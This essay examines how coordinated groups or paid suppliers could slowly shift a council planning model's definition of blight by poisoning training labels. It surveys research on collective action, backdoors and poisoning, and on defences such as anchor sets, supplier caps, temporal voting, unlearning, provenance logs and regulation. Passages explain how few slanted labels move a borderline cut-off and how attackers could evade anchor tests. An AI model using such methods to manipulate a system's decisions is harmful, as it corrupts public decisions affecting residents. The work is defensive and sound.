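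Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that identified each person's skills. The group inserted an unusual dash throughout its members' résumés and changed the recorded skill to the one it wanted. It needed to change fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data, to control the model's answers for résumés containing the dash. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and even then they could not reliably make that skill the model's first choice.

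These tiny groups are a poor guide to how many people it would take to redefine blight, because houses have no equivalent of the hidden dash and borderline houses are common. But Δ is small for a contested concept, which helps the group. If 100 honest labels for one kind of house split 55 to 45 in favour of "sound", Δ is 0.1, and 11 extra "blighted" labels would reverse the majority. In the résumé experiments, randomising some of the labels made the text-only method much more successful, which supports this reasoning. A model that draws a single line through all houses would be harder to move, because labels on neighbouring kinds of house would also constrain where the line falls.

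*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups acting on one model. Groups that want the same label for the same cases effectively pool their numbers. If groups of equal size want different labels for the same cases, none is guaranteed to succeed. The researchers also find that removing an established association is harder than planting a rare one, because the group has to outweigh everyone whose data still support the established association. In their main simulations, which used invented records of climate projects in city neighbourhoods, four groups together made up 40% of the data, a share that few local campaigns would come close to.

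### Participation or capture?

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", although they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. It is meant for people such as gig workers, whose income depends on platform software they cannot influence individually. By coordinating, they might stop a model from using a sensitive characteristic or help a vulnerable group get a better result. Residents affected by a planning model are in a similar position. If a council learns from their reports anyway, they have a fair claim to decide together what to report, much as they might sign a petition.

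Other researchers use less favorable terms. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) has "collusion" in its title, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes collective action as close to targeted poisoning. The second paper argues that most poisoning research looks for the best technique, but that with collective action, it matters more who is trying to influence the system and what they want.

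The objection to calling this participation is that some groups can organise far more easily than others. Hardt and colleagues provide the reasoning themselves, using a model from the economist Mancur Olson. Joining costs a member c, and people who stay out still get a share γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the burden of joining a group equals 5% of what complete success would be worth to a member. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the group is large enough to achieve 50% success. If outsiders get 99%, the group would need to achieve 500% success, which is impossible. Tenants who resist a wide definition of blight are close to this second case, because a narrower definition protects the whole street, including people who never filed a report. Tenants do organise, out of loyalty or anger as much as calculation,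 but they start at a disadvantage.

A land buyer who expects to keep most of the profit has no such problem. Hardt and colleagues also consider a sponsor who pays people to join until the group is large enough to sustain itself. The sponsor could be a trade union or a property company. Theories of collective action have long treated money as an alternative to numbers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the sociologists Marwell and Oliver, who held that a movement needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to get started. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of music recommendations. Someone who controls many playlists could use a collective's methods for private gain, and popular artists could use them to widen their lead.

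Openness doesn't fully answer this objection. A developer could publicly pay residents to report every cracked pavement in a district, and every report could be true. No one would be deceived, and the residents would have standing, but the district's definition of blight would still depend on who had the larger budget. Opposing campaigns might cancel out, but according to the theory, only if the groups are similar in size.

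English planning officers must weigh the arguments in a consultation instead of counting letters, which gives poorly funded groups some protection. Ordinary training has no equivalent, because a hundred similar examples influence a model more than a single example does, however well justified that example is. The tenants' association and the developer are both entitled to argue about what "blight" should mean, but it is much harder to justify letting either of them decide this by supplying more examples.

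## Protection that does not depend on noticing the drift

A council that keeps its old definition of blight on record can restore it without finding out who changed it. It can also limit how far new examples can shift the definition. Both measures work against unintentional drift as well as attacks, but the council has to set them up beforehand.

### Re-testing the same borderline houses

An anchor set is a fixed, protected collection of cases with agreed answers and reasons, which a council uses to re-test a system. For blight, a panel might inspect 200 borderline houses, agree whether each is blighted, and write down why. The council keeps these houses out of the training data, and out of the store of past cases if the tool uses retrieval. After each update, it runs all 200 through the new version and records which answers have changed.

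The parcels should have scores close to the cut-off, because a small shift doesn't change the answers for parcels further away. In the invented city, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so 200 parcels chosen at random include about two for each point on the scale. If the cut-off moved from 40 to 41.2, only two or three answers would change. If all 200 parcels had scores spread evenly between 30 and 50, there would be about ten for each point, and the same move would change about 12 answers.

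Suppose 12 anchors change after an update, all from "sound" to "blighted". If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all 12 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. A split of seven to five could easily happen by chance. If all the changes go the same way, at least six are needed to pass the usual 5% test, because five have about a 6% chance of doing so.

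This calculation treats the changes as independent, which they may not be. Retraining usually moves a cut-off slightly even when nothing is wrong, and when a cut-off rises, the answers for all the anchors it passes change in the same direction. The council can measure this effect by training the model several times on different random samples of trusted data and counting the changes. If harmless retraining often changes 12 answers in one direction, 12 such changes are not evidence of a problem.

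As with a drift detector, the comparison should be with the original answers, not the previous version's. Otherwise an attack that changes two anchors per update would never look unusual.

The test can still miss drift. An anchor set of terraced houses reveals little about how the model rates flats above shops. Changes in opposite directions can also offset each other. If the model starts giving more weight to peeling paint and less to bad plumbing, some anchors will change to "blighted" and others to "sound". The council should therefore check how many answers changed and for what kinds of house, as well as the direction of the changes.

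The test can also fail if the anchors leak. If they get into the training data, the model can learn their answers and keep giving them while its treatment of other houses drifts. An attacker who knows which houses are anchors can escape the test by slanting labels only on houses unlike them, and a supplier can tune the tool to pass on the anchors alone. The council should therefore run the test itself and keep some anchors that no supplier has seen.

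Anchor sets also work for tools that nobody retrains, because a new prompt, a new batch of retrieved documents or a vendor's new model can each shift the tool's decisions. The security agencies' guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. A retrieval store may change daily, though, so a monthly test is probably more realistic.

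### Limiting any one supplier's influence

The simplest limit is a cap on the share of labels that one supplier can provide. In the invented city with f = 0.9, a cap that cut the attacker's share from 5% to 1% would stop the line at about 42.8 instead of 50.3. Having officers label houses without seeing the tool's answers (f = 0) does more, since the line would stop at 41.5 without the cap and 40.3 with it.

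A cap works well for contractors, whom the council knows by name. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that one attacker can pose as many users, so a cap works badly for public reports. For web data, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. A council could similarly accept a label only when two separately hired firms agree. But honest firms often disagree about borderline houses, so this rule would discard many of the examples that determine the boundary between labels.

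The council can also delay the use of new labels, perhaps by six months, which gives an auditor or a whistleblower time to come forward. The agencies recommend a similar pause for sites such as Wikipedia, where freezing edits before each published snapshot gives reviewers time to catch bad ones. A delay doesn't stop a patient attacker, whose labels have the same effect six months later. It also means a new housing standard takes six months longer to reach the model.

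Another option is to accept cases, but never labels, from outsiders. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* analyses this defence for a simple model that updates after every example. How well it works depends on which honestly labelled cases the attacker can find. If some of them push the model directly towards the attacker's target, the attacker can reach it quickly, because each halving of the remaining distance takes roughly the same number of examples. If honest labelling rules out all such cases, no number of examples will reach the target. In situations between these two, an attack may be fast, slow or impossible.

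If a land buyer reports many houses that are falling down and have peeling paint, officers will correctly label them "blighted", and a model could learn to rely on the paint to identify blight.

Robust training methods make learning less sensitive to bad examples. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested two of them on simple, continuously learning classifiers of handwritten digits. The first method ignores a new example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. An attacker who supplied about 10% of the examples raised the rate of confusion between sixes and nines from 12% to 25% without this rule, but had no effect with it.

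The second method combines a classifier that learns quickly with one that learns slowly, and gives more weight to whichever does better on 200 trusted examples. When an attack began, the fast classifier's weight fell from 0.92 to 0.08, and it rose again after that classifier recovered.

Both methods suit sudden attacks better than slow ones. With the earlier logistic curve (k = 0.25 and a cut-off of 40), the model gives "blighted" a probability above 10% for every house that scores below about 48.8, so the first method would accept a slanted "blighted" label on a house that scores 45. As the cut-off rose, this limit would rise too. A stricter threshold would block more slanted labels, but Collinge and colleagues warn that it would also make the model adapt more slowly to real change. They also expect the rule to force attackers into subtler and more persistent attacks, and drift injection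 is one such attack.

### Letting the models from different months vote

Most research on poisoning measures an attack by the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi measure it by time instead, because an attacker can often add more examples easily but cannot backdate them. They define earliness as how long before the end of data collection the first poisoned example arrived, and duration as the time between the first and the last.

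The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote. If an attack began five months ago, it can have affected at most the five newest models. If the other 19 vote "sound" by a margin of more than five, the attacker cannot change the result even by controlling all five. Only one new model is needed each month, so the defence requires little extra training.

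Wang and Feizi tested this on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines from a 71-month period into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the method guaranteed the answers for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly overall.

That loss is small overall, but the effect varies widely by subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest twelve months of headlines instead of the latest month, its overall accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 53.2%. But its accuracy on world news, which changes quickly, fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. Ideas about blight probably change more slowly than world news, so a council might lose little accuracy by relying on older data until it changed its policy.

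Even if all 24 models agree, the guarantee holds only until the attack is about a year old, because by then half of the models may be corrupt. Protection against a five-year attack would require about ten years of monthly models, and the oldest would be voting using ten-year-old standards.

Borderline houses also have less protection than clear ones. If the models split 14 to 10 in favour of "sound", an attacker needs to change only three votes. The guarantee also assumes that data from months without an attack are clean. If officers follow the tool, poisoned data from January can affect their honest labels in June, so the damage outlasts the attack. Temporal aggregation is therefore a good defence against a campaign of a few months, but only a partial one against drift injection.

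### Repairing a model that has already drifted

To recover, a council needs old versions of the model, its data, its prompt and its store of documents. It can run the anchor set through each version to find when the answers began to change, then restore the last good one. The council will then have to add back any legitimate changes made since that version.

A signed provenance log helps separate good data from bad. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. These precautions can detect tampering with stored labels, but not labels that were already slanted when an authorised supplier signed them.

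Investigators can also look for the training examples that most affected the model. Influence functions estimate how much a model's answers would change if a particular training example were missing, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find and remove poisoned data. For a blight model, such a search would turn up many honest labels, since any label on a borderline house has a large influence. The council could use the results to choose which houses to inspect again, but not to identify who was dishonest.

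Once investigators have a list of bad examples, the obvious repair is to retrain the model without them. This takes little computing time for a model trained on a few thousand parcels, but it may not work if the list is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated part of the training data for image classifiers, usually 1%, then removed some of the manipulated examples and retrained, as if the rest had not been found. Retraining did not remove the harmful effects even when they took out 80% of the manipulated examples.

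Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the poisoned examples, removed a backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of those examples. It failed completely in another test that changed only labels, as a dishonest contractor would, by swapping the labels on half of the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, later reduced the average accuracy lost to this kind of repair from 5.68% to 1.41%, though for hidden triggers rather than slanted labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

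Partial cleaning might work better against a shifted cut-off than against a backdoor, because in the simple formula the first shift shrinks in proportion to the attacker's share. But these experiments leave out the possibility that honest labellers' standards shift too. After ten cycles in the invented city, with f = 0.9, the cut-off has reached 48.2 and the honest labellers' standard has risen to about 47. If the council deleted all the attacker's labels from the latest data and retrained, the cut-off would fall only to about 47. To get back to 40, the council would need labels from before the attack or new ones from people who had not been using the tool.

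Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model without fully retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an easy version of this task, giving them a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing effort of the original training. In tests on an image classifier and a small language model trained on film reviews, none of the methods consistently matched full retraining.

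Some of the failures would have been easy to mistake for success. One attack poisoned 2.5% of the images and cut the classifier's accuracy to about 70%. Further training on clean data brought it back to 87%, close to the 89% that retraining achieved. The same method also left the classifier accurate after attacks aimed at particular images, but it usually failed to remove the poison. A common audit, which checks whether a model still responds to the deleted examples as it does to training data, missed traces that a more sensitive test found.

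Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because poisoned examples shift a model more than ordinary ones do, and because they may shift it in a direction that further training on clean data does little to reverse.

Results for plain label-flipping are somewhat better. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), correcting the flipped labels reduced the damage, although no method removed it completely. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied a lot with the attack and its settings. One method kept its accuracy after unlearning 2,500 flipped labels but not after unlearning 5,000.

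A council with its own small model can afford to retrain it, so it has little reason to use unlearning. Unlearning matters more for vendors' large language models, which may be too expensive to retrain fully. If a vendor reports removing some poisoned data this way, the council should rerun its anchor set before relying on the repair.

### Decisions already made

Repairing the model does not change past decisions. If the invented city had assessed 400 parcels in each of the ten cycles, the drifting model would have labeled about 220 of the 4,000 as blighted when the original standard would not have. The city could find them by rerunning all the old cases through the restored model and listing those with a different result. An officer would then have to review each one, because the original reviewer may have had other reasons for the decision.

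People affected by drift may miss their chance to complain before anyone discovers it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check whether parked vehicles have paid, and that drivers have six weeks to appeal against a fine. That deadline works when a driver can see the error in a photograph, but not when a council discovers two years later that its definition had shifted. The council would then have to contact owners itself and offer to reconsider their cases.

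In England, someone whose planning application the council wrongly refused can apply again. A wrongly granted permission is harder to reverse, because opponents normally have only six weeks to challenge it in court. The council can revoke it before the building work is finished, but usually has to pay compensation. Demolition cannot be undone, which is a good reason to require a fresh human assessment each time, however reliable the tool has been.

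### Changing the definition by recorded decision

A council can treat its definition of blight as a public document with a version number. Each version would contain the written policy, most of the anchor set with its reasons, and the settings of the software that applies them. The definition would change only when someone with authority to change it recorded a decision. If councillors voted to count a lack of heating as blight, the panel would revise the relevant anchors, the developer would update the tool, and version 4 would replace version 3.

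If 12 anchors then change and no recorded decision explains them, it is much harder to pass the change off as new policy.

The prompts given to language models need the same treatment. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a public collection of prompts that residents write and maintain together. Each prompt is stored with the name of the group that wrote it, the place and value it concerns, and a log of who changed it, when and why. In the strictest of three arrangements, organisations representing minorities can veto outputs they consider harmful, and a veto suspends the prompt until someone reviews it.

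The pilot used 443 prompts from community groups in Montréal, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317 by paraphrasing and similar methods. A language model chose between a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a compromise option on disputed questions about streets and transport. It chose the compromise 24% of the time with one person's prompt, and 48% to 52% of the time with prompts from the collection. In an invented log of 50 harmful outputs for each arrangement, fixing one took an average of 30.5 hours with open contributions and 5.6 hours with the veto.

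This is thin evidence for protection against drift. The pilot used one model, the single author's prompt was deliberately opinionated, and nobody tried to attack the collection or tracked its effects over several years. Compromise answers are also not necessarily better. The open collection, which anyone with an account could add to, produced about as many compromises as the strictly managed ones, so the gain may come from having many authors rather than from the rules. The change log would be the most useful part for a council to adopt, because it would help the council trace a shift in the tool's answers to a particular edit.

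Anchor cases and numbered standards favour the people who choose them. If a panel of surveyors decides which 200 houses count as blighted, the tool will keep applying the surveyors' view, and each later test against those houses will make that view look more official. Tenants who think damp matters more than roof tiles could find it harder to change a numbered public standard than to change the habits of a few officers.

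The objection is weaker for detecting drift than for deciding where the line should be. A test for movement needs only a stable starting point, so it works even if the original answers were biased. Any bias becomes a danger when the council uses those answers to correct the tool. The council can reduce that danger by recording how the panel voted on each house, publishing the reasons, and reviewing the set on a fixed schedule. When the set changes, running the old and new versions side by side for a while helps keep the change from hiding drift.

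Published reasons also give people something to dispute. Alfrink and colleagues draw on a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system reached its answer, and a justification, which uses an outside standard to show that the answer is appropriate. An owner who learns that a model gave weight to the porch has an explanation, but to dispute the decision, the owner needs to know why a sagging porch should count as blight.

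Choosing the panel's members is harder. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants in Amsterdam who work with AI, using a video of an imaginary camera car whose decisions residents could challenge. The interviews raised the concern that the people who take part may not represent the city, and suggested tying public AI to existing democratic practices. For blight, this would mean elected councillors approve each version after hearing from a panel that includes tenants and owners. Councillors can also be unrepresentative or open to lobbying, but they have to vote in public, and residents can remove them.

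### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal duty to prevent drift injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to remain accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their makers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after it goes into use, its makers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations, which is the feedback that f measures.

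These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems the Act lists as high-risk, as the National Law Review reported that month.

Many planning tools would fall outside the list in any case, because it does not mention land-use planning. It does include systems public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and the Act's introductory text gives housing assistance as an example. A tool that scores families as "in need" of housing help would probably be covered, but one that classes houses as blighted or drafts reports on loft conversions probably would not.

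The wording also leaves gaps in protection for tools that are covered. Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, and a surveying firm under contract to label houses is arguably authorised. The rule on feedback is for systems that continue to learn, so it may not apply to a fixed model that retrieves its own past decisions.

In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its guide to attacks on AI. The guide classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its types of poisoning include attacks that damage a model generally, attacks on chosen cases, and backdoors. Drift injection falls between the first two because it affects a whole class of borderline cases but not the rest. The guide provides a shared vocabulary, and following it is voluntary.

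The agencies' guidance is also voluntary, but more practical. Besides signed records and repeated verification, it recommends cleaning the data before every round of training, including removing statistically unusual examples. It also recommends combining several models, so that poisoned data may affect only some of them, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify slanted blight labels if nobody had identified them as compromised.

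English councils are outside the EU and generally have no duty under the AI Act when they use tools such as PlanAI or PlanAssist in England. A council can still write similar protections into its contracts, including advance notice of model updates, access to earlier versions, and the right to test each update on a private anchor set before it goes live.
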